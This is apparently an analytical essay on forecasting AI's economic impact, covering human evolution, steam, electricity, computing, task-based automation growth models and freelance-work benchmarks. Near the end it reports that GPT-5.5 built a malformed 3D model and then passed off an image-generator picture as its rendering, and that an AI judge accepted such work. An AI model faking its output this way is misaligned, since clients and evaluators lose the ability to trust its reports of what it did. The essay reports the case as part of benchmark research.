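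Defenders of a late change can reply that such finds are rare before about 50,000 years ago and that some of the behaviors disappeared again. But older objects are less likely to survive. Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas (2009) showed with a simulation that complex skills can build up once enough people are in contact, and vanish when populations shrink. A sudden burst of art and tools could therefore happen without any change in the brain.

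### What one case can support

Even if the human leap was sudden, it is a single case. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from few cases, says that after $s$ successes in $n$ trials the chance of another success is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

One sudden leap in one case gives an estimate of 67%. Counting the growth of brains from monkeys to apes as a second case, which didn't bring a clear leap on the tests above, lowers the estimate to 50%. Dividing primate evolution into ten steps, with a leap in only one, lowers it to 17%. The estimate depends almost entirely on how one counts the cases, which was Christiano's point when he asked why Yudkowsky's class left out chimpanzees.

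The human example is also subject to a selection effect, because only a species capable of technology can ask how technology arose. The existence of one such species is therefore weak evidence of how often evolution produces them. How quickly humans developed is better evidence, because a slowly developing species could have asked the same question.

It is hard to say what "quickly" means for AI, however, because neither the origin of life nor the split between apes and Old World monkeys is obviously the right starting point for the comparison. Six million years is about 0.16% of the history of life, and the same share of the 70 years since AI research began is about six weeks. Schmitt and colleagues date the split between apes and Old World monkeys to between 24 and 29 million years ago. Six million years is nearly a quarter of that time, and the same share of 70 years is about 16 years.

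The leap was extremely slow by human standards. Yudkowsky calculates that a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, or about 19,000 years at 25 years per generation. Our species is around 300,000 years old but has farmed for only about the last 12,000. Nearly all the technology that separates us from chimpanzees came long after the brain had reached its modern size, as knowledge accumulated, populations grew and, much later, world economic growth accelerated.

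A similar leap in AI could take far less time because it wouldn't have to wait for genes to spread or children to grow up. Developers can copy a finished model onto thousands of computers in a day, and the copies can use everything people have already written. But this argument rests on how software works, and human evolution adds little to it. The human case makes it more plausible that a small change can have very large effects, which helps anyone who is asked to name a mechanism before setting a base rate aside. It can't show that AI has such a change ahead of it, or whether developers would get there in one step or many.

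## General-purpose technologies in economics

Economists study another kind of generality, one with more precedents than the single case of human evolution. A *general-purpose technology* has uses in many industries, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Steam power, electricity and computers are the standard examples. Each took decades to change nearly every kind of work.

### The criteria

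Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the usual definition in *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* (1995). As Jovanovic and Rousseau restate it, such a technology has three characteristics:

1. *Pervasiveness*: it spreads to most sectors.
2. *Improvement*: it gets better over time, and so keeps getting cheaper for its users.
3. *Innovation*: it makes it easier to invent and produce new products or processes.

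The second and third can reinforce each other. Better electric motors encourage engineers to design machines around them, and the larger market makes it worthwhile to improve the motors again. But motor makers and machine designers may also wait for each other, which is one reason Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expected innovation to come too late.

A general-purpose technology does not have to be intelligent. Electricity reached nearly every workplace, but each machine that used it had a narrow purpose and had to be invented separately. Knowing how to build a refrigerator was little help in building an electric furnace. Conversely, a computer that could learn any job but cost a billion dollars an hour to run would be generally intelligent without being a general-purpose technology, because hardly anyone would use it.

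### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam did not supply as much power to the British economy as water did until 1830. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam added to the yearly growth of output per worker. His method multiplies the growth of steam power per worker by the share of national income that went to the owners of steam engines, then adds the savings from cheaper power. Between 1870 and 1910, steam power per worker grew by 3.9% a year and the income share was 2.2%, so the extra engines contributed

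$$0.022 \times 3.9\% \approx 0.09\%\ \text{a year}$$

Cheaper power added 0.05 points and railways 0.07, bringing the total to 0.21. Crafts used a similar method to compare steam with computing and telecommunications in the United States.

| Technology | Period | Points added to yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
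| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Computing and telecoms, US | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Steam contributed about 21 percentage points of growth in total over 150 years, with only one point coming before 1830. In the published version of the study, Crafts (2004) finds that steam's contribution peaked about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

Early steam engines ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. The boilers needed for high pressure were too expensive for textile mills until the 1840s. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power. By the early 20th century, engines burned about a fifteenth as much coal as pre-Watt engines to do the same work.

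These figures leave out indirect benefits, such as those from factories clustering in cities. Crafts thinks including them would make the late peak more pronounced, because the indirect benefits were probably larger after 1850.

### Electricity

The first commercial power stations opened in London and New York in 1882. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) reports that in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged in the following decade.

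In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the shaft's motion to each machine. At first, many owners only replaced the engine with a large electric motor that turned the same shaft. This saved some fuel but left the factory otherwise unchanged. The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-story buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

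The new designs spread slowly, partly because they took a long time to work out and partly because a manufacturer with a sound steam-powered mill had little reason to tear it down. They therefore appeared first in growing industries that needed new buildings anyway. David estimated that the spread of motors could statistically account for about half of a five-percentage-point acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth between the 1910s and the 1920s.

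### The stored-program computer

Computers are a closer precedent because each machine is itself general. In 1936, Alan Turing described a *universal machine*, which can read a description of any other computing machine and do what that machine would do. People had to plug in cables and set switches for each new problem on ENIAC, an American electronic computer finished in 1945. On June 21, 1948, an experimental computer in Manchester became the first electronic machine to run a program stored in its own memory. Given enough memory and time, such a computer can carry out any computation.

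William Nordhaus found in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) that computing had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion compared with calculation by hand, depending on the measure. This is about 41 to 46 doublings. He also found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, with much slower progress before it.

Nordhaus found a lasting change in the pace of computing progress, but universality, Turing's kind of generality, probably did not cause it. Electronic parts switch far faster than gears and relays, and ENIAC already had that advantage when people still had to rewire it for each new problem. Universality helped later by letting one design serve many customers, whose spending paid for better chips.

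Someone still had to write each program. In 1951 the British tea-shop company J. Lyons began valuing its bakery output on a computer it had built itself. A universal machine could have done the same for any bakery, but most had neither a computer nor a program. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s, almost half a century after the Manchester computer.

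Crafts, in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, thinks the real puzzle is why economists expected so much from computing so soon. By his figures, computing and telecommunications accounted for half of American productivity growth even between 1974 and 1990, and their contribution then was well above steam's at its peak. Part of the difference arises because American statistics treat faster computers as higher output. Correcting for this would, by Crafts's rough estimate, lower computing's contribution by a little under 0.2 percentage points, leaving it still above steam's.

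### The productivity J-curve

Measured productivity can also mislead while a new technology is spreading. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). To use a general-purpose technology well, companies have to retrain staff, redesign procedures and build up data. This work is an investment, but national accounts mostly don't count its results as output.

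A hypothetical company has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its procedures for two years. Measured output per employee falls by 10%, although the ten are producing something valuable. When they return to their old jobs, everyone uses the new procedures and produces $110,000. Measured output per employee rises by 22%, from $90,000 to $110,000, but the real improvement over the starting point is 10%. Measured productivity dips and then climbs steeply, in the shape of a J.

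Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that, after adjusting for hidden investment related to computer hardware and software, American productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed. Measured productivity could therefore accelerate sharply without a jump in the technology. Weak productivity figures soon after a new technology appears are also hard to interpret, because wasted investment would produce the same dip.

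### How AI meets the criteria

AI clearly meets the improvement criterion, since the broad index of capabilities has risen steadily for years. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2023) tested pervasiveness in *GPTs are GPTs* (GPT also stands for "general-purpose technology"). They called a task *exposed* if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. They estimated that about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half.

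Much of the estimated effect also depended on further invention. A model alone could speed up about 15% of tasks, but the share rose to between 47% and 56% when the estimate included software that people might build around the model. People and GPT-4 made these judgments from written descriptions of jobs, and they did not estimate how soon anyone would build the software.

Surveys of actual use give much lower figures. In August 2024, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 40% of American adults used generative AI. But Narayanan, in a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, stresses that they used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, which would raise labor productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. A year later, Bick, Blandin and Deming found that use had risen to about 55% of adults and 5.7% of work hours. They estimated that generative AI could have raised productivity by up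 to 1.3% since ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

That is less than computing added every year in the late 1990s, but it is fast compared with steam, which took about 70 years to add one percentage point. Both AI figures are based on how much time people say they save, and some of that time may not turn into extra output. In a study of 25,000 Danish workers, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found that users saved around 3% of their time, with no measurable effect on their pay or hours. All these surveys predate the AI agents of 2026, which can do much longer tasks alone.

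### AI as normal technology

The best-known argument for putting AI in this reference class comes from Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they don't mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because methods, applications and adoption each move at their own speed. Narayanan divides the process into four stages:

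| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | The gap between doing a task once and doing it reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Learning to use it, and safety |
| Adaptation | Highly personalized software | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

*AI as Normal Technology* describes progress in methods, the first stage, as a "ladder of generality". On each higher rung, people need less effort to make a computer do a new task. The stored-program computer removed the need to rewire the machine. Machine learning removed the need to spell out the rules for each task, as long as someone could supply examples. One might imagine a system at the top that needs no separate applications.

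AlphaZero shows how well this can work in games, where a program needs little more than the rules and enough computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it works much less well where mistakes are costly and nobody can simulate the task accurately. Their example is a tool that Epic, a medical software company, sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already suspected. A more general method would not by itself have prevented this, because the error was in how people applied the method.

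In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view, because they do not predict that AI will stop improving. They also distinguish *deployment*, which makes a capability available, from *diffusion*, in which people change how they work. OpenAI could give hundreds of millions of people access to reasoning models at once, but almost a year later fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on a given day.

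Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence now looks weaker. They note that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months and then took about a year to reach 200 million, which suggested that growth slows after curious people have tried it. By October 2025, OpenAI was reporting 800 million weekly users. But that figure doesn't show that many of those users had reorganized their work, a change Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slow.

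### An AI that helps to install itself

Steam engines and motors could not help people work out how to use them. People had to devise each application, build it, and teach others to operate it, and much of the delay with these earlier technologies came from this work. A capable enough AI could do part of it, such as studying a company's procedures, proposing better ones, writing the software and training the staff. This is the strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor because it is consistent with their history and gives a reason why AI might not follow the same pattern.

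Programming already provides some evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that more general models do not remove the work of building products, and that a social network's recommendation system can need around a million lines of hand-written code in addition to the model. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply by oliviahelens, says this claim is already out of date. Some companies now write very little code by hand, and AI has written about 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If so, AI is speeding up the second of the four stages.

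AI also needs fewer new buildings than electricity did. Offices already have computers and networks, and models can now operate ordinary software through the screen, so an employer can try one without replacing anything. But factories that used electric motors to turn their old shafts got most of the gains only after they changed their layout, and the same may be true of offices that use a model to do a clerk's old steps in the old order.

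How much faster adoption could get depends on how much of the delay AI can shorten. Take electricity's 40 years and suppose that AI could do a share $s$ of the necessary work, $k$ times as fast as people. If the steps have to follow one another, adoption takes

$$40 \times \left[(1-s) + \frac{s}{k}\right]\ \text{years}$$

If AI does half the work ten times as fast, the 40 years shrink to 22, and even infinite speed on that half would leave 20. If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast, they shrink to less than 8.

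Narayanan and Kapoor think the share AI can't speed up is large. In the *guide* they point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology although the drawbacks are obvious. Better software wouldn't settle who pays for the change or who approves it. They also find that AI often speeds up steps that weren't causing the delay. In legal disputes, both sides can use it to produce more work without either gaining an advantage. For the same reasons, they doubt that AI that improves its own design would escape these limits, though they concede they are more likely to be wrong if such AI arrives.

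oliviahelens objects that slow institutions are evidence about institutions, not about AI. That is true, but a forecast of AI's economic effects has to include both. The objection does limit how far one can extend the forecast, since organizations that adopt AI slowly may lose business to new ones built around it. Much of electrification happened that way too, in new factories rather than converted ones.

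### A base rate for effects

Sudden jumps in a technology's ability are rare, and being "general" in the economic sense gives little reason to expect one. A technology can be pervasive and keep improving without improving suddenly. The clearest jump in these histories was in computing, and it probably came from electronics.

Steam, electricity and computers provide a base rate for the delay between a technology and its main economic effects. The delay was at least 40 years in all three cases, so Laplace's rule gives an 80% chance that the next case will be slow too. This estimate is too high, because economists often cite these cases to illustrate delay, and electricity and computers both took much less time than steam. Using the rule also assumes that AI is the same kind of case, but none of the three earlier technologies could devise or install its own uses. The more of that work AI can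 do, the less useful their delays are for predicting how long AI will take.

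## Labor substitution in theory: why the last tasks matter most

Finding uses for a new technology, building products with it and training staff to use it are all paid work. An AI that could do this work and every other job would be a full substitute for labor. Economists have modeled how such an AI would affect growth and wages, and their answers depend heavily on whether it can do every job or only almost every job.

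Common definitions differ on whether AI must be able to do all work or only most of it. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". AI Impacts' surveys of researchers ask about *full automation of labor*, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. A system that could do 60% of paid work would meet the charter's definition and leave 40% to people. In the standard model of automation, automating that last 40% can matter far more than automating the first 60%.

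### The task model

The model treats output as a combination of many tasks. If $X_i$ is the amount of task $i$ that gets done and $a_i$ is its importance, total output is

$$Y=\left[\sum_i a_i X_i^{(e-1)/e}\right]^{e/(e-1)}$$

The number $e$ is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When $e$ is near zero, production works like a recipe, and extra eggs are no use without flour. When $e$ is above 1, enough of one task can make up for having none of another. Most models of automation set $e$ below 1, so a task that machines can't do yet limits the output of the whole process. Economists call this a *bottleneck task* or a "weak link".

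With $e = 0.5$, the formula works like travel time. If a trip has ten one-hour stages and nine become instantaneous, the trip takes one hour instead of ten, and further progress on those nine won't shorten it.

Now suppose that people do all the tasks for the same wage, and that tasks making up a share $s$ of total cost become free. In a competitive market, each task's share of cost is

$$a_i\left(\frac{X_i}{Y}\right)^{(e-1)/e}$$

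Free tasks can be done in unlimited amounts. Because the exponent is negative when $e$ is below 1, their terms in the sum shrink to zero, which leaves a fraction $1-s$ of the original sum. If the displaced workers stay where they are, output is therefore multiplied by at most

$$(1-s)^{e/(e-1)} = (1-s)^{-e/(1-e)}$$

If they move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there, those tasks get $1/(1-s)$ times as many workers. This raises output by the same factor again:

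$$(1-s)^{-e/(1-e)}\times\frac{1}{1-s} = (1-s)^{-1/(1-e)}$$

| Share of work that becomes free | $e=0.3$, workers stay | $e=0.3$, workers move | $e=0.5$, workers stay | $e=0.5$, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 720 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

These are ceilings, since no task ever becomes completely free. They disappear if $s$ reaches 1, because no bottleneck remains and both expressions become infinite. They also disappear if $e$ is 1 or more. When $e$ is exactly 1, output is a product of powers of the $X_i$, so it grows without limit if any one of them does. When $e$ is above 1, the exponents in the sum are positive, so a single unlimited task again makes output unlimited.

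In these formulas, the last tasks matter most because output rises by the same factor each time automation halves the share of work left to people. With $e = 0.5$ and workers who move to the remaining tasks, going from no automation to 50% quadruples output, and so does going from 99% to 99.5%.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) point out in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that if machines take over a steady 1% of today's tasks every year, growth is slow for decades and then extremely fast. With the same assumptions as before, output grows by 2% in the first year, by 23% in the year when automation goes from 90% to 91%, and by 300% in the year when it goes from 98% to 99%.

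### How strongly the bottlenecks bind

William Baumol observed in 1967 that sectors where productivity grows quickly, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while sectors that improve slowly take up more of it. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) apply this to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, suggesting that growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In their model, growth can stay modest even when machines do nearly everything, though it can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

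Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, try to measure how strong the bottlenecks are. One clue is that the share of American business income going to computers and related technology has fallen from a peak of about 4.3% around 2000 to about 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other tasks, that share should have risen. They set $e$ at 0.3.

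With that value, even huge advances have small effects on output. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so making it infinitely productive would raise output by less than 1%. Cognitive work that a remote worker could do is perhaps a third of the economy, and making all of it free would raise output by less than a fifth.

Erdil and Besiroglu get much larger numbers from nearly the same model. They take $e$ from a review of American data that found a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. If 90% of work became free and workers moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise between 66-fold and about 49-million-fold. The ceiling puts little practical limit on output once $e$ is close to 1, though the higher figure isn't a serious forecast. Jones and Tonetti reply that such studies measure how well capital replaces labor when companies can also automate more tasks, so the elasticity between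 tasks should be lower.

Much of the gap also comes from different assumptions about displaced workers. Jones and Tonetti's simple examples keep them in their old tasks, while Erdil and Besiroglu move them to the remaining ones. If 95% of work became free and $e$ were 0.3, output would rise 3.6-fold under the first assumption and 72-fold under the second. The answer probably lies in between, since some accountants could learn to care for dementia patients or rewire old houses, but not all would do it well.

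Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 87% of the growth in American business productivity since 1950 would have been lost if machines had taken on no new tasks after that year. In their account, switching a task to a machine brings little gain at first, because companies switch when the machine costs about as much as the worker. The benefit comes later, because machines improve faster than people do. The paper is preliminary, and its history of which tasks machines took over comes from asking ChatGPT. If automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the data would no longer show that machines improved much faster than workers.

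They also simulate future growth. If AI continues the pattern of the whole business sector, growth rises slowly to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would otherwise be. If the entire economy behaves as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. The second simulation starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate.

What happens after that depends on the last few tasks. In the faster simulation, income becomes infinite before 2060 if machines can eventually do everything. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to around 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In the slower simulation, the two futures look the same for the next 75 years. Decades of ordinary growth would therefore be weak evidence against a later explosion.

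Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously people take bottlenecks. The date of automation matters too. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, describes a scenario of Jones's in which growth reaches 13% by 2040, but predicts at least 30% by then, expecting automation to come sooner than Jones assumes.

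### If some tasks stay out of reach

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh build a model that ranks tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. In the model, the difficulty of the hardest task machines can do grows exponentially. Machines eventually do every human task if there is a limit to how demanding those tasks are, perhaps because the brain has finite computing power. Without such a limit, some work always remains for people.

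They simulate four scenarios, with $e = 0.5$:

| Scenario | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, forever | Grows about 2% a year | Keep rising |
| Machines can do everything within 20 years | Growth settles at 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| Machines can do everything within 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
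| Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Grows more slowly after the initial burst | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Wages can collapse before machines can do everything, because displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks. Once there are more than enough people for those tasks, a worker earns only what a machine would. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, that wage is a little over a third of the starting wage. If some tasks still require people, wages can recover as the economy builds more machines, because people become scarce again relative to machines.

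Society might also choose to reserve some jobs for humans. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such preferences would hold back output much. They calculate that output could still rise about eightfold even if people insisted on human workers for a quarter of all tasks and $e$ were only one third.

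### When labor can be built

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider past technologies as a reference class. Electricity, cars and computers changed daily life, but income per person in rich countries kept growing at about 2% a year. They accept that this record makes a typical new technology, even cheap fusion power, unlikely to cause *explosive growth*, in which world output rises at least 30% above its previous peak in a year.

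They think AI that could do most or all paid work would be an exception, because labor is the one major input that investment can't readily increase. A trucking company can order another truck today, but a new driver takes about twenty years to grow up. If machines could drive, load, repair and manage, the company could use its profits to buy more of everything it needs, and the extra output would pay for further expansion. Partial automation doesn't have this effect, because the company eventually still has to find more people.

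This is a much better reason than breadth alone to set the base rate aside, because it includes a mechanism and none of the technologies in AI Impacts' collection could replace human labor in every kind of work. Whether AI can, or soon will, depends on how much human work it can already do.

How fast such an economy would grow depends on how quickly machines pay for themselves and how much people reinvest. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, machines produce half their own value each year and a tenth of them wear out. Once labor is a negligible part of production, growth is therefore half the savings rate minus a tenth. They get 18% because people end up saving 56% of output:

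$$0.56 \times 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.18$$

At the start of the simulation, people save only about 22%. If they saved 25% in the long run, the same economy would grow by just 2.5% a year, even with complete automation.

Explosive growth requires less saving in Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate because they assume cheaper machine workers. They used a common estimate of the brain's computing power to calculate that hardware equivalent to one worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. At that price, saving 20% of output would be enough for growth of 30% a year. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assumed, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. But they expected the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years, which would offset the tenfold increase in a little over eight years. The estimate leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

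Land and energy could also become bottlenecks. Korinek and Suh show that a resource in fixed supply can eventually stop growth, even if machines do all the work. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that growth must stop somewhere but think the limit is distant. People use about a thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth and have built on less than 2% of its habitable land. Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can automate nearly everything.

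*We Won't be Missed* (2025), by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, gives a calmer picture of full automation. Restrepo uses "bottleneck" for any work the economy must expand to keep growing, whether or not machines can do it yet. Energy production and scientific research are possible examples. *Supplementary* work, such as live entertainment, is valuable but not essential to growth. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Under these assumptions, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, and people may keep some of the supplementary work because replacing them isn't worth the cost.

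Without progress in science, the economy in Restrepo's model ends up growing as fast as its computing power. Growth does not explode, partly because he takes the growth of computing as given. In Erdil and Besiroglu's models, a richer economy can buy more computers, which make it richer still.

Restrepo expects people to keep earning wages, up to the cost of the computing power that could replace them. If that computing costs $20 an hour, no employer has a reason to pay a worker more than that. Labor's share of total income falls toward zero as other income grows, but he shows that total wages would be no lower than before AGI, because workers could always set up their own economy without AI and earn what they used to.

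Restrepo's guarantee is compatible with Korinek and Suh's collapse in wages because the two models start from different economies. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers earn high wages at first partly because they work alongside machines, and an AI-free economy would have to compete for those machines. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if production depends on other scarce resources. Since nearly all jobs require land, buildings or equipment, his guarantee is hard to rely on.

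### Growth modes as a reference class

Someone who expects full substitution could compare it with earlier changes in the whole economy's growth rather than with individual inventions. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) describes two million years of world output as three *growth modes*: hunting, farming and industry. In the revised version, each mode grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before. If world output now grows by 3% a year, it doubles in about 23 years. Another hundredfold speed-up would cut this to about three months.

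In this reference class, drastic acceleration is normal. But the class contains only two transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, and these provide little evidence about when the next one will come or how large it will be.

The data are also poor. The economist Brad De Long used population estimates to extend modern output figures back to one million B.C., and Hanson then adjusted them to match newer estimates of prehistoric population. Much of the long curve is therefore a guess about how many people were alive. Estimates of the speed-up vary too. Erdil and Besiroglu put the increase in growth rates since the agricultural era at about 30-fold, well below Hanson's figure for a single step.

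They also use this history to estimate how often a new bottleneck appears as growth accelerates. For most of history, more people produced more ideas and more food, which supported still more people. This loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children. Counting that as one new bottleneck in a 30-fold acceleration, they get a 40% chance that another will appear before growth speeds up tenfold. They think the chance is lower for AI, because they see no obvious resource that would run out so soon.

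Even a new growth mode would mean faster growth rather than a single jump in output. At 3% a year, an economy takes almost nine years to grow by 30%. If its growth rate suddenly rose to 30% a year, it would be about eight years ahead of its old trend after one year and about 16 years ahead after two.

### Two arguments about thresholds

AI Impacts considers two further reasons why steady technical progress might have sudden effects. One is the *payoff threshold* argument, that usefulness can jump even if ability doesn't. Boats may get better gradually, for example, but at some point they can reach the next island.

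AI Impacts replies that people will put extra effort into crossing a threshold if they expect a large reward. Suppose guns became a hundred times as useful once their bullets reached 500 meters per second. Manufacturers whose bullets only reached 100 meters per second would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach 500. The new gun would be much better but also much more expensive, so value for money wouldn't jump, though bullet speed still might.

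For AI, this implies that developers should concentrate on the remaining bottlenecks as they become more valuable. That needn't make progress smoother, because heavy spending on the last few tasks could bring them all within reach at about the same time. Developers may also spend too little, because a company that automates the last step in shipping would collect only part of the gain to everyone who ships goods.

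The *human-competition threshold* argument holds that being slightly better than people is very different from being slightly worse, because people do almost all the work. AI Impacts replies that people vary widely in skill, and that a machine's advantage over them varies from task to task. Machines should therefore overtake people gradually, unless employers have to choose either a person or a machine for a whole job.

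This is a good argument against the idea that machines will overtake people everywhere at once, but it doesn't address the threshold in the task model, which occurs when people have no tasks left. Even if machines overtook the worst translators in one decade and the best electricians three decades later, automating the final tasks would still have a larger effect than automating the earlier ones.

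Once someone has built one AI that can do every job, it may be cheap to make millions more. AI Impacts points out that any software is cheap to copy, and that a new program usually replaces one that was only slightly worse. Hardware could also slow the spread of such an AI. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computers could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labor force. A sudden gain in what AI could do might therefore take years of chip production to show up fully in output.

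AI may not need to replace people at every task to cause harm. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that bottlenecks delay the benefits of AI because most of them have to be removed before growth speeds up, but that damaging a single link can break the whole chain. An AI that is superhuman only at programming could help someone attack the financial system.

### Whether the last tasks fall together

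Full substitution would be more sudden if AI became able to do the last tasks in quick succession. In January 2023, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated that AI would take only about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains that "able" here means intelligent enough; companies might still have to adapt the AI to each job and, for work such as plumbing, give it a body.

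Davidson's model ranks AI systems by *effective compute*, the computing power used to train them, adjusted for better software. He guessed that an AI able to do every job would need between 10 and a billion times as much effective compute as one able to do 20% of them, most likely around 10,000 times. He expected effective compute to grow about tenfold a year for a while. At that rate, a 10,000-fold gap would take four years to cross and a billionfold gap nine, before AI speeds up its own development.

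The size of the gap is mostly guesswork. One argument for a small gap is that less intelligent people can probably do 20% of jobs, and their brains differ in size from those of the most intelligent people by less than a factor of ten. But AI's strengths differ so much from people's that this comparison may not mean much. The model also has dozens of other uncertain inputs, and the rapid acceleration disappears under its "conservative" settings.

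The forecast is also dated. Davidson expected investors to recognize AI's importance around 2034 and AI to be able to do all jobs by about 2043. In 2023, Astral Codex Ten already called the date for investors far too late. Being wrong about when the process starts doesn't show that he was wrong about how long it takes, but the two estimates share many assumptions.

Erdil and Besiroglu think physical work is the most plausible reason for a long delay in automation. Walking over rough ground feels easy to people because the ability evolved over millions of years, but machines may need a great deal of computing to do it well. Even so, Erdil and Besiroglu consider 30 to 40 years about the longest the transition could take. If the last tasks were all physical, a breakthrough in robotics could automate many of them at once, whereas tasks as different as nursing, diplomacy and roof repair would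 more likely be automated one at a time.

Restrepo shows that the answer also depends on whether computing or methods for automating work are scarce. If the methods exist but computing is scarce, companies automate a job's tasks gradually as computing gets cheaper, and wages change smoothly. If computing is plentiful but the methods are missing, companies can automate a task as soon as a method for it is discovered. Workers who lose their last hard-to-automate task this way see their pay drop at once, even if the rest of the economy is changing slowly.

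## How much human work current systems can do

In all of these models, growth and wages depend on which tasks machines can do. Three widely used tests give very different impressions of which tasks those are. In one, the best systems finished about 16% of freelance projects to a professional standard. In another, they matched or beat experts on roughly 74% of office tasks. In the third, they could complete technical tasks that take a person about a week.

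### Whole freelance projects

The lowest figure comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tested AI agents on real freelance jobs from start to finish. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the test has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, game development and video animation. They represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and almost $600 per project. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the AI's version is at least as good.

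When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports mid-2026 rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Not all of the gain came from the models, because the newer ones also had a better harness, in which a second agent criticizes the work and the first revises it. Stronger models have come out since and would probably score higher.

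One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs were crude on close inspection. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model, then faked an attractive picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from the model.

The center also tried to replace the human judges with an AI judge calibrated on older models. The AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges accepted 6.25%. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it to catch the fake bathroom picture, for example. AI judges are bad at this for the same reasons AI workers are.

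An employer would therefore still need someone to check the work. The cost of failed attempts matters too. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If it spent all of that every time, each acceptable project would cost

$$\frac{\$150}{0.158} \approx \$950$$

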